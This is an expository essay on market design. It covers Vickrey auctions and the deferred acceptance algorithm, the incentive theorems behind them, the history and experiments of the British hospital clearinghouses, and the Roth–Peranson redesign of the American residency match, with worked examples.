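# The Economist as Engineer: Market Design Practice and the Weight of Incentive Theorems

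## Market design as engineering and the theorems it starts from

Market design is the branch of economics that writes rules for markets. The rules set who may make offers and in what order, what counts as a bid, who gets what, and at what price. Most markets never had a designer, but some need one because the ordinary way of trading has broken down or because a government wants to sell something it used to give away. In the 1990s economists played a large part in writing the rules for two such American markets. One was the clearinghouse that places new doctors in their first hospital jobs. The other was the series of auctions in which the Federal Communications Commission sells licences to transmit on radio frequencies.

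Alvin Roth, who led the redesign of the doctors' clearinghouse, drew a general lesson from both in *The Economist as Engineer* (Roth 2002). He argued that designers cannot work only with the simple models economists use to understand markets in general, because designers are responsible for the details. He compared market design to building suspension bridges. In the simplest physical model of a bridge, gravity is the only force and the beams are perfectly rigid. The model is elegant and general, and bridge builders rely on it. But they also need to understand metallurgy, soil mechanics, and the sideways forces of wind and water. Engineers cannot solve many of these problems on paper, so they use physical models and computation. As they come to understand the complications, they can build longer and stronger bridges on the same basic physics.

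The same paper also makes a less flattering comparison, between market design and surgery. English barbers had charge of surgery for centuries, and the two trades did not fully separate until 1745. The arrangement made some sense, since barbers knew how to keep blades sharp and stanch blood. Still, surgery improved once it was connected with medicine and biology, and those fields improved too. Roth expected computer programmers to design many of the markets of the internet age because, much like the barbers, they have some of the essential skills.

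He put forward three theses. The first is that experiments and computation are natural complements to game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when the result depends on what others do. Experiments can isolate the effect of a rule, which observation seldom can. McKinney and Roth, in *Experimental Economics*, give the example of cattle and flowers, which sellers auction under different rules. The goods themselves are so different that comparing the two markets reveals little about the rules.

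His second thesis is that designers should publish what they did and learned in enough detail for others to build on. He quotes two economists who studied the 1984 sale of the railway company Conrail and complained that people who choose a method of sale almost never discuss the experience. His third thesis is that design raises new questions for theory. For example, both the doctors' market and the radio auctions turned out to involve complements, which are items worth more together than separately. The theory of the time handled complements badly.

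Roth divides the complications of real markets into two kinds. The first kind comes from the strategic environment, meaning the moves open to participants and the possible outcomes. For example, two doctors who are a couple may want jobs in the same city. The second kind comes from the behaviour of real people, who may not be the simple maximisers of theory even when the environment is simple. A designer who has corrected the model of the environment therefore still does not know whether people will behave as the model assumes.

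### The plumber

Fifteen years later, the development economist Esther Duflo argued in *The Economist as Plumber* (2017) that engineering does not finish the job. In her account, a scientist supplies the general framework, and an engineer fits it to a particular situation, knowing or assuming which features of that situation are important. A plumber then installs the machine, watches what happens and tinkers with it.

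Her opening example is from Tangiers, where in 2007 the water company had built the infrastructure and was offering poor households interest-free loans for a home connection. Fewer than 10% took one. Applying meant a trip to the municipal office with supporting documents. When researchers visited randomly chosen households, photocopied the documents there and delivered them to the office, take-up rose to 69%. A model of credit or water demand would be unlikely to include photocopying as a variable.

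Roth's engineer starts from the outcome she wants and builds a machine to reach it, while Duflo's plumber starts from the machine and tries to find out what each of its features does. The engineer simulates a market or recreates part of it in a laboratory, and both methods can only include features that somebody thought to put in. The plumber prefers field experiments, which also include the features nobody thought of. Duflo cites Boston's assignment of pupils to schools as a case that needed both engineering and plumbing. Economists helped choose the mechanism, but the city still had to decide how to explain it to parents, how to persuade them that they could rank schools honestly, and whether to limit the number of schools on a list.

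Duflo also reports the verdict of Paul Klemperer, who designed auctions and advised bidders in them, that most of the literature on auctions is "of second-order importance for practical auction design". Parag Pathak reached a similar view of school choice. But Klemperer says in the same sentence that good auction design is "mostly good elementary economics", and both men knew the elementary part thoroughly before they found the rest dispensable. Their verdict is therefore a reason to understand the basic theorems well, including what each one assumes.

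### Why honest bidding is dominant in a second-price auction

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' actions, such as bids or rankings, into an allocation and sometimes payments. A dominant strategy is one that does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting true preferences is a dominant strategy for every participant.

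The standard example comes from the economist William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. He proposed selling a single item by sealed bids, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $100. Only the highest rival bid affects her. The table gives her profit for three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Profit if she bids $80 | Profit if she bids $100 | Profit if she bids $120 |
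|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $90 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $110 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |
| $130 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

No other bid beats $100 in any row. Bidding $80 changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then she misses a purchase she would have been glad to make. Bidding $120 changes it only when the highest rival bid is between $100 and $120, and then she buys at a loss.

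To prove this in general, let *v* be her value, *b* her bid and *r* the highest rival bid. Her profit is *v* − *r* if *b* is greater than *r*, and zero if *b* is smaller. Her bid affects whether she wins, but not the price she pays if she does. She wants to win when *r* is below *v* and lose when *r* is above it, and bidding *b* = *v* achieves this for every possible *r*. She does not need to know or guess *r*, or assume that her rivals bid sensibly.

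In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid. A bidder who values the item at $100 can't profit by bidding $100, so she has to bid less, and how much less depends on the competition. Vickrey found the exact answer for the case where *N* bidders draw their values independently and evenly from the same range starting at zero. In equilibrium, each bids the fraction (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value, so our bidder offers $50 against one rival and $80 against four. An equilibrium is weaker than a dominant strategy, because her bid is the best one only if the others follow the same formula and she is right about their number and the range of their values. Vickrey thought a main advantage of the second-price rule was that bidders could stop appraising the market and consider only what the item was worth to them.

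Charging the third-highest bid would not be an improvement, because honest bidding would no longer be dominant. Suppose a bidder values the item at $100. If her two rivals bid $110 and $90, an honest bid of $100 loses, while a bid of $115 wins at a price of $90 and earns her $10. If they bid $112 and $110, the same $115 bid wins at $110 and loses her $10. Her best bid therefore depends on what the others bid.

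### Deferred acceptance with three applicants and three hospitals

Prices alone cannot determine who works where in a market for first jobs at hospitals, because hospitals set the salary in advance and both sides care whom they get. Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper, proposed that a satisfactory assignment in such a market should at least be stable. A matching is stable if no participant would rather be unmatched and no applicant and hospital both prefer each other to what the matching gives them. An applicant and hospital who do prefer each other in this way are called a blocking pair, and they have a strong incentive to arrange a match outside the clearinghouse.

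Take three applicants and three hospitals with one post each. They rank each other, from best to worst, as follows.

| Applicant | Ranking | Hospital | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lake, City, Hill | City | Ana, Chloe, Ben |
| Ben | City, Lake, Hill | Lake | Chloe, Ana, Ben |
| Chloe | City, Lake, Hill | Hill | Ana, Ben, Chloe |

If the applicants choose in turn, with Ben first, Ana second and Chloe last, then Ben takes City, Ana takes Lake and Chloe is left with Hill. This matching is unstable because Chloe prefers City to Hill and City prefers Chloe to Ben.

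Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance procedure works in rounds. Each applicant applies to her first choice. Each hospital holds the best application it has received, without yet accepting it, and rejects the others. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and each hospital compares the new applications with the one it holds. The rounds continue until nobody has another application to make.

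In the first round, Ana applies to Lake, and Ben and Chloe apply to City. Lake holds Ana. City prefers Chloe, so it holds her and rejects Ben. In the second round, Ben applies to Lake, which prefers Ana and rejects him. In the third round, he applies to Hill, which has nobody and holds him. No applications remain, so the matching becomes final: Ana at Lake, Chloe at City, and Ben at Hill. Ben would rather be at City or Lake, but each prefers the student it has, and there is no blocking pair.

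Once participants submit their rankings, a computer program can make the applications and rejections for them. The hospitals can also do the proposing. In that case, City and Hill offer their posts to Ana, and Lake offers its post to Chloe. Ana holds City's offer and rejects Hill's. Hill then makes an offer to Ben, who holds it. The resulting matching, with Ana at City, Chloe at Lake and Ben at Hill, is also stable. City and Lake now have their first choices, and Ana and Chloe have their second.

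### Four theorems about simple matching markets

Roth collects the main results about such markets in four theorems, which hold in what he calls a "(too) simple" model. Every applicant wants one job and has a strict ranking of hospitals. A hospital may have several posts, but its opinion of one applicant does not depend on whom else it hires.

A stable matching always exists (Theorem 1), and deferred acceptance proves it by producing one. If an applicant ends up preferring another hospital to her own, she must have already applied there and been rejected for someone the hospital liked better. A hospital gives up an application it is holding only for a better one, so it still doesn't want her. The procedure must also end, because no applicant applies to the same hospital twice. With *n* applicants and *n* hospitals that have one post each, it stops within *n*² − 2*n* + 2 rounds, or five rounds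 when *n* = 3.

According to Theorem 2, when applicants propose, the result is the best stable matching for every applicant and the worst for the hospitals. When hospitals propose, the reverse holds. It is a little surprising that applicants agree on which stable matching is best, since they compete for the same jobs. In the example, Ana and Chloe both prefer the first matching to the second, and Ben has the same job in each.

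Under Theorem 3, every stable matching gives jobs to the same applicants and fills the same posts, and a hospital with vacancies in one stable matching gets exactly the same people in all of them. If the example had a fourth hospital that all three applicants ranked last, it would stay empty whichever side proposed. Administrators therefore cannot fill an unpopular hospital's vacancies by choosing a different stable matching.

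By Theorem 4, when applicants propose, stating their true preferences is a dominant strategy for them. The intuition is that a rejection doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere. Gale and Shapley described an applicant who fears that telling a college it is his third choice will hurt his chances there. Under deferred acceptance that fear has no basis. Hill considers Ben in the third round exactly as it would have in the first, so applying to City and Lake beforehand doesn't reduce his chances at Hill.

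Roth (1982) gives the full proof in *The Economics of Matching*. He first shows that if any false ranking helps an applicant, she would do just as well with one that puts the job she ends up with at the top. Next he shows that if such a lie leaves her no worse off, it leaves no other applicant worse off. In the last round of the honest run, whoever applies goes to a place where nobody else has applied, as Ben does at Hill, and he ends up there under the lie as well. Working backwards from that round, Roth shows that everyone who found a place in the same round as the liar or later keeps it, including the liar. A false ranking therefore cannot improve the liar's own result, though it can improve other applicants' results without making hers worse.

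Hospitals have no such assurance. Suppose applicants propose, and City's true ranking is Ana, Chloe, Ben, but it swaps the last two names on the list it submits. In the first round, City now holds Ben and rejects Chloe. Chloe applies to Lake, which drops Ana for her. Ana then applies to City, which drops Ben. Lake rejects Ben, and he ends up at Hill. The process takes the full five rounds, and City gets Ana, its true first choice, because it misreported the order of its second and third choices.

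No mechanism can always produce a stable matching and also be strategy-proof for everybody. The same small market, which follows an example in Roth's 1982 paper, proves this. Under the true rankings, only two matchings are stable, the one the applicants prefer and the one City and Lake prefer, and a stable mechanism has to choose one of them. If it chooses the applicants' matching, City can make the swap just described, and the only stable matching for the stated rankings is then the one City prefers. If it chooses the hospitals' matching, Ana can swap her second and third choices and state Lake, Hill, City. The only stable matching then gives her Lake, her true first choice.

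No mechanism can be both stable and strategy-proof for everybody. Letting applicants choose in turn, as teams do in a football draft, is strategy-proof for everybody because the hospitals' rankings play no part, but we saw that it can produce an unstable result. Roth proposed in 1982 to keep stability and confine the incentive to lie to one side, preferably the institutions. Their preferences tend to be more regular than those of individuals, since they rest on grades and exam scores, and a court can examine them. Many clearinghouses have since adopted deferred acceptance, which, as Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) put it, is strategy-proof for one side of the market. Economists have a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, for whether participants can easily see that honesty is in their interest.

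### What an incentive theorem leaves open

An incentive theorem is a proof that, within a stated model, some behaviour is in each participant's interest. The two results above, for bidders and for applicants, each show that telling the truth is optimal in any market that fits the result's model. Applying either result to a real market requires a second premise, that the market fits the model. The proof cannot establish this premise, which is a claim about software, contracts and people and has to be checked in the market itself.

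Small departures can matter a good deal. Suppose the clearinghouse lets each applicant list only two hospitals. If Ben honestly lists his top two, City and Lake, both reject him and he has no job, but if he lists City and Hill, he gets Hill. The deferred acceptance algorithm is unchanged, but the limit on the length of the form, one of the details that Duflo assigns to the plumber, has made it a mistake for Ben to list his true top two.

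Auctions have a similar problem. Vickrey assumed that bidders do not collude, and he also worried about sellers. Suppose our bidder offers her full value of $100 and the highest genuine rival bid is $70, so she should gain $30. If the seller can read the bids and slips in a false one at $99, she gains only $1. Had she offered $80, the false bid would have been $79 and she would have gained $21. She therefore does better to bid below her value against such a seller. Vickrey proposed having a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids before the seller saw any of them, an institution designed to make the theorem's premise true.

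Even in a market that fits M perfectly, the theorem establishes only what would serve the participants' interests. Whether they recognise this and act on it is a question about behaviour, Roth's second kind of complication, and needs separate evidence.

When Roth began work on the doctors' clearinghouse, he found that the medical market, with its couples and other linked jobs, did not satisfy the assumptions of the four theorems. Only the impossibility result carried over, and even the existence of a stable matching was no longer guaranteed. The impossibility result survived because its proof needs only one bad case, and that case is still there when the class of markets grows to include complicated ones. A theorem that something holds in every simple market may fail in the larger class.

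When a theorem's assumptions fail, its reassuring conclusion may still be true or nearly true. Gale and Shapley conceded that their assumptions had carried them into "the world of mathematical make-believe", but thought that some of the ideas might still be useful. As a designer, Roth needed to know how often problems would occur and how much damage they would do. Neither theorems nor counterexamples gave him that, because theorems took the form "in a simple model, the following things always happen", while counterexamples showed only that problems could sometimes arise in complicated markets. In the doctors' market the simple theory turned out to be a surprisingly good guide, which he put down to "unanticipated good luck", since the theory had suggested the result without explaining it.

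## British hospital clearinghouses in the field and in the laboratory

If a clearinghouse produces an unstable matching, some applicant and hospital would both gain by bypassing it. We can't tell from theory whether they will. From the 1960s on, regions of Britain's National Health Service set up clearinghouses for new doctors and used different rules, which created an unplanned test of this question.

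The regions wanted to stop unravelling, the drift of hiring to ever earlier dates. Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, traces its history. A new doctor needed two posts before full registration, six months in medicine and six in surgery, and senior doctors called consultants filled these posts by private agreement. Consultants who waited risked losing the good students, so they made offers earlier, which made waiting even riskier. By the late 1960s they were hiring students a year and a half before graduation. Students who accepted early often regretted it when a better offer came, and some broke their word. One attempt to fix common dates for applications and offers only led to the same problems over a shorter period.

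The American clearinghouse, which had worked well since the early 1950s, was an obvious model. Over a dozen British regions introduced something similar. Students and consultants still met and interviewed, but then each sent in a ranking, and a fixed procedure turned the rankings into a matching. Nobody yet knew that the choice of procedure mattered, and regions made up their own.

### The Newcastle rule

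Newcastle's clearinghouse opened in 1967. It multiplied the consultant's ranking of the student by the student's ranking of the consultant, and made matches in order of the product, lowest first. Pairs who ranked each other first had a product of 1 and were matched first, followed by pairs with a product of 2. Birmingham had adopted nearly the same rule a year earlier. Economists call this kind of procedure priority matching.

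The rule can produce bad matches for people in the middle of each other's lists, even though it looks even-handed. Suppose five consultants have one post each and five students need one post each. Three consultants and three students are mutual first choices, so the rule matches them immediately, leaving Dr Grey, Dr Hall, Tom and Una. Dr Grey ranks Tom fourth, behind the three matched students, and Tom ranks Dr Grey fourth, behind the three matched consultants. Every student ranks Dr Hall last, and every consultant ranks Una last. Una's first choice is Dr Grey, and Dr Hall's first choice is Tom.

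| Possible pair | Consultant's ranking of student | Student's ranking of consultant | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Grey and Tom | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Dr Grey and Una | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Dr Hall and Tom | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Dr Hall and Una | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The two pairs with a product of 5 are matched first, Dr Grey with Una and Dr Hall with Tom. Dr Grey and Tom each end up with their last choice, although they would prefer each other. Deferred acceptance would have matched them with each other.

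The following year, having learned from experience, Dr Grey approaches a promising student before the match, and they agree to list each other first. Their product is then 1, so no one else's rankings can prevent their match. She has even more reason to do this in a larger market, where, as Roth points out, a consultant in her position could end up with her fifteenth choice if that student ranked her first, because a product of 15 takes priority over a product of 16.

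Private deals also encourage more private deals. Each one removes people whom others rank near the top of their lists, so an honest participant's best available partner is further down, and the product of the two ranks is higher. Roth proved that honesty is not a dominant strategy for anyone under this rule, and that there are many equilibria in which everybody lists a single name. Newcastle came close to one shortly before it gave up the scheme in 1981, when up to 80% of students and consultants were listing only a first choice.

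John Anderson, the postgraduate dean at Newcastle, had a different explanation. His region had 202 posts and at most 130 graduates a year, and consultants in outlying hospitals rushed to fill theirs. This may well have added to the pressure, but it can't be the full explanation. Great Britain as a whole had at least 2,900 posts for about 2,200 graduates, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1970). Cardiff also had more posts than local graduates, yet its clearinghouse, which used a stable rule, lasted. Early hiring also requires students to accept early offers, and students with plenty of posts to choose from can often safely wait. *Unraveling Results from Comparable Demand and Supply* (Niederle, Roth and Ünver, 2010) models a market in which workers' quality becomes known only late. In that model, inefficiently early matching can occur in equilibrium only if demand and supply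 are comparable.

### Which clearinghouses lasted

Edinburgh also began with priority matching, in 1967, and dropped it within about two years. H.R.A. Townsend, a clinical neurophysiologist with a part-time post in the university's department of machine intelligence, wrote a replacement based on deferred acceptance, which Cardiff adapted around 1971. Townsend had to fit his algorithm to local customs, such as letting Edinburgh surgeons specify that they wanted no more than one woman at a time. The simple theorems do not cover this case, because the surgeon's opinion of one applicant depends on whom else he hires, but Roth proved that a stable matching still exists.

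In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth lists the clearinghouses whose rules he knew and whether they were still running in 2002.

| Clearinghouse | Rule | Status in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| American residency match | Stable | Running, with a new design |
| About 30 American medical specialties | Stable | Running |
| Edinburgh, from 1969 | Stable | Running |
| Cardiff | Stable | Running |
| Dental residencies | Stable | Running |
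| Osteopaths, from 1994 | Stable | Running |
| Pharmacists | Stable | Running |
| Canadian lawyers | Stable | Running, except in British Columbia since 1996 |
| American sororities | Stable in equilibrium | Running |
| Cambridge | Unstable | Running |
| London Hospital | Unstable | Running |
| Newcastle | Unstable | Abandoned |
| Birmingham | Unstable | Abandoned |
| Sheffield | Unstable | Abandoned |
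| Edinburgh, 1967 | Unstable | Abandoned |
| Osteopaths, before 1994 | Unstable | Abandoned |

Five of the seven unstable rules had been abandoned, and all nine stable ones were still running, though British Columbia's lawyers had left theirs. This record counts against two other explanations of why clearinghouses succeed. If they succeeded simply by sparing people a chaotic search, Newcastle's should have lasted. If they had to rule out mutually beneficial deals among groups of any size, Edinburgh's might well have failed. When each student needs two posts, even a stable matching can leave several consultants and students who would all gain by trading places. But such trades are hard to find and organise, while one consultant and one student can make a deal just by talking to each other.

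Cambridge and the London Hospital are the awkward cases. Both awarded points for each rank and used a computer to find the matching with the highest total. At the London Hospital, a first choice earned 20 points, a second 14, a third 9 and a fourth 5. In Roth's three-by-three example, the only stable matching joins two pairs of mutual first choices, worth 40 points each, and a third pair who rank each other last, worth 18, for a total of 98. Splitting one of the first-choice pairs and matching its members with the third pair creates two matches worth 34 each. This raises the total to 108, so the computer chooses this unstable matching.

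An agreement to list each other first was therefore less safe under this rule than under Newcastle's. These were also two of the smallest markets, each serving a single medical school. F.J. Goodwin, an official at the London Hospital's medical college, wrote that refusing a post "would be considered pretty bad form and the candidates know it". Roth suspected that such social pressure kept the schemes going. He also considered whether participants had learned to submit rankings that got round the rule's defects.

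The field evidence was not enough to decide between these explanations. The comparison of Newcastle with Edinburgh has a similar weakness, because the two regions differed in local culture and in their dealings with neighbouring regions as well as in their rules. Edinburgh's own change of rule avoids some of these differences, but it is a single case, and Roth could find out little about how the first scheme failed.

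### The same two rules in a laboratory

Kagel and Roth, in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, compared the Newcastle rule with deferred acceptance in otherwise identical small markets. In each market, six people played firms and six played workers. Half of each group was labeled "high productivity" and half "low productivity". A match with a high partner paid about $15 and a match with a low partner about $5, with individual variations of up to $1 either way. Anyone left without a partner earned nothing. Everyone therefore wanted a high partner, but they disagreed about which one was best.

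A market lasted three periods, and a firm could make one offer per period. Matching in the first period cost each partner $2, matching in the second cost $1, and matching in the third was free. The best high partner was worth less than $1 more than the worst, so matching early just to get a favourite made no sense. The reason to match early was congestion, because if two firms waited until the last period and made offers to the same worker, at least one went unmatched.

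Each session began with ten such markets. In the next fifteen, a clearinghouse replaced the third period, and participants still without a partner submitted rankings to it. Three sessions used the Newcastle rule and three used deferred acceptance. The instructions were the same under both rules and did not describe the algorithm.

Kagel and Roth measured early matching by the total penalties in a market, which would be $24 if everyone matched in the first period. The average rose from $5.46 in the first five markets to $7.74 in the next five, as participants learned to match earlier. The average fell slightly when the clearinghouse opened, by about the same amount under either rule. By the last five markets, it had fallen to $1.74 under deferred acceptance but was still $6.14 under the Newcastle rule, not significantly below the level before the clearinghouse.

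The difference came entirely from the high types. Low types had matched early mainly because they feared having no partner, and both clearinghouses removed most of that risk. High types also risked getting a low partner, which would cost them about $10. The Newcastle rule produced 0.84 mismatched pairs per market, against 0.20 under deferred acceptance, so avoiding the Newcastle clearinghouse was worth a dollar or two to high types.

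The experiment also let researchers observe the transition to a clearinghouse, which participants in real markets often have reason to hide. Roth had supposed that most people would try a new clearinghouse and then judge it by its results. In the laboratory, however, high types kept trying to match early, and some used the clearinghouse only because they had failed to match early. Under deferred acceptance they did well there, and workers then began to refuse early offers, some time before firms stopped making them.

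This result depends on the stakes. In five earlier sessions, Kagel and Roth had paid $5 less for a match between two high types, which halved the cost of a mismatch. In those sessions, early matching among high types dropped by about half as soon as a clearinghouse opened, whichever rule it used, and did not change significantly afterwards. This makes sense, because people will pay to match early only if it saves them from a larger loss. Priority matching therefore does not always do worse, a qualification missing from Roth's summary of the experiment in *The Economist as Engineer*.

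### Why did Cambridge and the London Hospital survive?

Ünver, in *On the Survival of Some Unstable Two-Sided Matching Mechanisms*, added the London Hospital's points rule to the experiment and ran three sessions with each of the three rules. If the points rule explained why the two schemes lasted, it should have limited early matching. In the last five markets, penalties were $0.97 higher under the points rule and $1.77 higher under priority matching than under deferred acceptance. The difference between the two unstable rules was not statistically significant, but with three sessions of each, only a large difference would have been detectable. The points rule also gave 3.4 of the 12 participants, on average, a partner of the other type, compared with 1.1 under priority matching and 0.4 under deferred acceptance.

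These results favour Roth's idea about social pressure, but only by elimination. As Ünver notes, nobody had yet tested that idea in a laboratory.

An earlier simulation had produced a different result. *Backward unraveling over time* (Ünver 2001) used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on natural selection. It starts with random strategies, each a string of numbers that specifies when to make or accept early offers and what ranking to submit. A ranking could misstate preferences in any way or leave names off. The strategies play against one another, and the program then forms the next generation by copying the most profitable, splicing parts of others together and making a few random changes. After 40 generations without a clearinghouse and 120 with one, early matching had almost disappeared under both deferred acceptance and the points rule, but not under priority matching.

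Part of the explanation is how long participants had to learn. When Ünver later ran simulations for 25 markets, the length of a laboratory session, the points rule did worse than deferred acceptance, as it had with people. Over 160 markets it caught up, because the simulated participants learned to submit false rankings that together produced nearly stable matchings, so they no longer needed early contracts. Roth took the comparison to suggest that genetic algorithms, given a wide range of strategies, might learn to manipulate unstable rules more thoroughly than human subjects did.

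The London scheme began in 1973 and the Cambridge scheme in 1978, so their participants also had time to learn. But students go through the match only at the start of their careers. The algorithm passes on what worked from one generation to the next, and it is not clear that medical schools do the same.

### From twelve people to a national market

A laboratory market of 12 people can show that a change of rule is enough, on its own, to change when people match, which the British comparison could not. The doctors in the British markets, however, had their careers at stake rather than a few dollars. Kagel and Roth stress that the same pattern appeared in both settings.

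Kagel and Roth did not intend their experiment to predict the size of the effect in a real market. The figures of $1.74 and $6.14 depend on the costs they set for matching early and for getting the wrong partner, and nobody knows the equivalent amounts in a real market. Much of the harm in hiring a doctor two years early comes from not knowing how good she will be, and the experiment replaced that uncertainty with a fixed fee. The two rules produced different results only when mismatches were expensive, so a designer would have to find out which version of the experiment a given profession resembles.

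The experimenters also left out reputation by scrambling participants' identity numbers between markets, though reputation may be what kept the London Hospital's scheme going. Each laboratory market was closed, while British regions had neighbours. In 1987 a government working group reported that some districts outside the matching schemes were advertising posts as much as 18 months ahead, apparently to recruit before the schemes did. A stable rule in one region cannot prevent that, and Roth thought the most promising remedy was a single national market with a stable procedure like Edinburgh's.

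## The redesign of the American residency match

The United States had had a single national clearinghouse since the early 1950s. American hospitals, too, had once hired students two years before graduation. In 1945 the medical schools stopped this by withholding transcripts and letters of reference until an agreed date. Students with an offer from one hospital and a place on the waiting list of a better one then held the offer for as long as possible, so waiting lists barely moved and everyone rushed to decide at the deadline. After several years of adjusting the deadlines, the profession set up what is now the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Roth later showed that its algorithm, which predated Gale and Shapley's paper by about a decade, was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing. Into the 1970s, hospitals filled over 95% of their posts through the program.

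Couples then began to leave the match. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2010) reports that women made up 8% of American medical graduates in 1967–68 and 21% ten years later, so marriages between new doctors became more common. Until 1983 such a couple had to name a "leading member", whom the clearinghouse matched first. It then removed distant jobs from the partner's list and tried to place the partner nearby.

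Suppose a couple most wants two particular jobs in Boston and, failing that, two particular jobs in New York. The leading member gets one of those Boston jobs, but the partner gets a poor job in the same city. If the two New York hospitals prefer this couple to the people they have, a few phone calls could undo the match. Roth explains the problem by a law of marriage that "you can't be happier than your spouse". From 1983 couples could rank pairs of jobs, and many returned to the match.

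The clearinghouse faced a wider crisis of confidence in the mid-1990s. Contributors to the journal *Academic Medicine* argued over whether the algorithm favoured hospitals and whether students could do better by misstating their preferences. Student organisations and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen pressed for changes. In autumn 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned Roth to design a new algorithm and compare it with the old one. He worked with Elliott Peranson of National Matching Services, a company that runs clearinghouses. The board adopted their design in May 1997, and the match first used it in March 1998.

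Some theory supported the students. In a simple market, deferred acceptance with hospitals proposing gives applicants their worst stable matching, and some of them can gain by misreporting their preferences. But the residency match was no longer a simple market, and nobody knew how large either effect was.

### A market with no stable matching

Kojima and colleagues give an example, adapted from earlier work, in which one couple is enough to rule out a stable matching. Amy and Raj are a couple and will accept only Amy at North Hospital and Raj at South Hospital. Carl is single and prefers North to South. Each hospital has one post. North prefers Amy to Carl, and South prefers Carl to Raj.

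| Assignment | Who would rather make another arrangement |
|---|---|
| Amy at North, Raj at South, Carl without a job | Carl and South, which prefers him to Raj |
| Carl at North, South empty | Amy, Raj and both hospitals, since North prefers Amy to Carl and South prefers Raj to nobody |
| Carl at South, North empty | Carl and North, which has a vacancy |
| Both hospitals empty | Carl and North |

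Every other assignment gives Amy or Raj a job that the couple would refuse. No stable matching exists, so no algorithm can find one.

The difficulty arises because the couple treats the two posts as complements. If Amy were willing to work at North while Raj went without a job, then Amy at North and Carl at South would be stable. Carl would still prefer North, but it prefers Amy. South would turn down Raj in favor of Carl, so the couple could not get both posts, though they would still want them.

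The other theorems about simple markets also no longer hold when the market includes couples. There may be several stable matchings but none that every applicant likes best, and different stable matchings may leave different people without jobs. Honesty may no longer be a dominant strategy, even for single doctors. Finding out whether a given market has a stable matching is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large market.

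Couples, who made up about 4% of applicants in the 1990s, were one of several complications. Between 8% and 12% of applicants sought a second-year post that also required them to find a first-year post. About 7% of residency programmes had arranged to pass unfilled posts to another programme, and a few wanted an even number of residents.

### How the new algorithm works

In a simple market, as we saw, a hospital never has reason to regret a rejection. With couples in the market, it sometimes does.

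In a variant of the example, South prefers Raj to Carl, and the couple will also accept a pair of jobs in another city. North is holding Amy. South has rejected Carl to hold Raj, and Carl has gone to East Hospital. Dana then applies to North, which prefers her to Amy, so Amy and Raj take the jobs in the other city and Raj's post at South falls vacant. South would now rather have Carl than an empty post, and Carl would still rather be at South than at East.

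Roth and Peranson's *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* describes an algorithm that returns to such cases and repairs them one at a time.

1. All posts start empty. Applicants enter one at a time, with couples entering together.
2. A new applicant applies down her list from the top until she reaches a hospital that has a vacancy or prefers her to someone it is holding. A full hospital releases the person it likes least, who then applies down his own list in the same way. Couples apply to pairs of jobs.
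3. If a hospital releases one member of a couple, the other member gives up their post too. The hospital with the new vacancy goes on the "hospital stack", a list of hospitals to check later, and the couple applies to the next pair on its list. A couple can displace two people at once. One of them applies elsewhere immediately, and the other waits on an "applicant stack".
4. When no applicants are waiting, the algorithm takes a hospital from the hospital stack. It identifies all the applicants so far admitted who would rather be at that hospital and whom the hospital would take. They join the applicant stack and apply again from the top of their lists.
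5. When both stacks are empty, the matching is stable for everyone admitted so far, and the next applicant enters.

In the example, South goes on the hospital stack when Raj leaves. When South's turn comes, Carl gets another chance to apply there and moves from East.

This procedure produces the same matching as applicant-proposing deferred acceptance when there are no couples or other linked posts, but it may never finish when there are. In the original market of Amy, Raj and Carl, suppose Carl enters first and takes North. Amy and Raj then apply, and North drops Carl for Amy. Carl applies to South, which drops Raj for him. Amy has to give up North, so Carl moves back there. With South empty again, Amy and Raj can displace Carl as before, and the cycle repeats.

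Roth and Peranson therefore added a loop detector, which logs the posts that fall vacant in this way and checks for repetition. The algorithm can escape some loops by processing people in a different order. This does not work when a loop arises because no stable matching exists, and how often that would happen in practice was an empirical question.

### Rerunning past matches

The designers had the lists that applicants and hospitals submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996, and first used them to decide the order of processing. In a simple market, the order in which applicants enter does not affect the result, but with couples it can. Roth and Peranson reran the matches of 1993, 1994 and 1995 with couples entering first, last, or mixed in with single applicants, and varied the order in other ways.

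Two-thirds of these runs gave the same matching as the baseline. In most of the others, only two applicants got different jobs. The largest difference was in 1994, when 12 of more than 22,000 applicants got different jobs after one couple did worse and set off a chain of displacements. Roth puts the typical effect at about 1 match in 10,000, with no consistent winners or losers.

The order in which applicants entered the algorithm made more difference to the amount of computation. Every run ended in a stable matching, but one run on the 1994 data, with couples mixed in among single applicants, went through 148 loops, while no run with couples last went through more than two. The final design therefore admits all single applicants before any couples.

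The next question, which had divided the profession, was how much it mattered who proposed. The table compares the new algorithm with the old one on the same submitted lists. In the old algorithm, hospitals did most of the proposing.

| Year | Applicants | Different result under new algorithm | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
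| 1994 | 22,353 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 21 | 12 | 9 |

Over the five years, the change would have affected 91 of about 111,000 applicants, fewer than one in a thousand. In a simple market all 91 would have been better off, but the linked posts would have left 26 worse off. For example, an applicant who gets a better second-year job may need a different first-year job to go with it. She takes that job from someone else, who moves down his list and may displace a third person.

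The number of applicants with places also changed slightly, which cannot happen in a simple market. One applicant lost a place in 1987 and one gained a place in 1996. The theorems' conclusions therefore did not hold for this market as a whole, but they held for nearly everyone in it.

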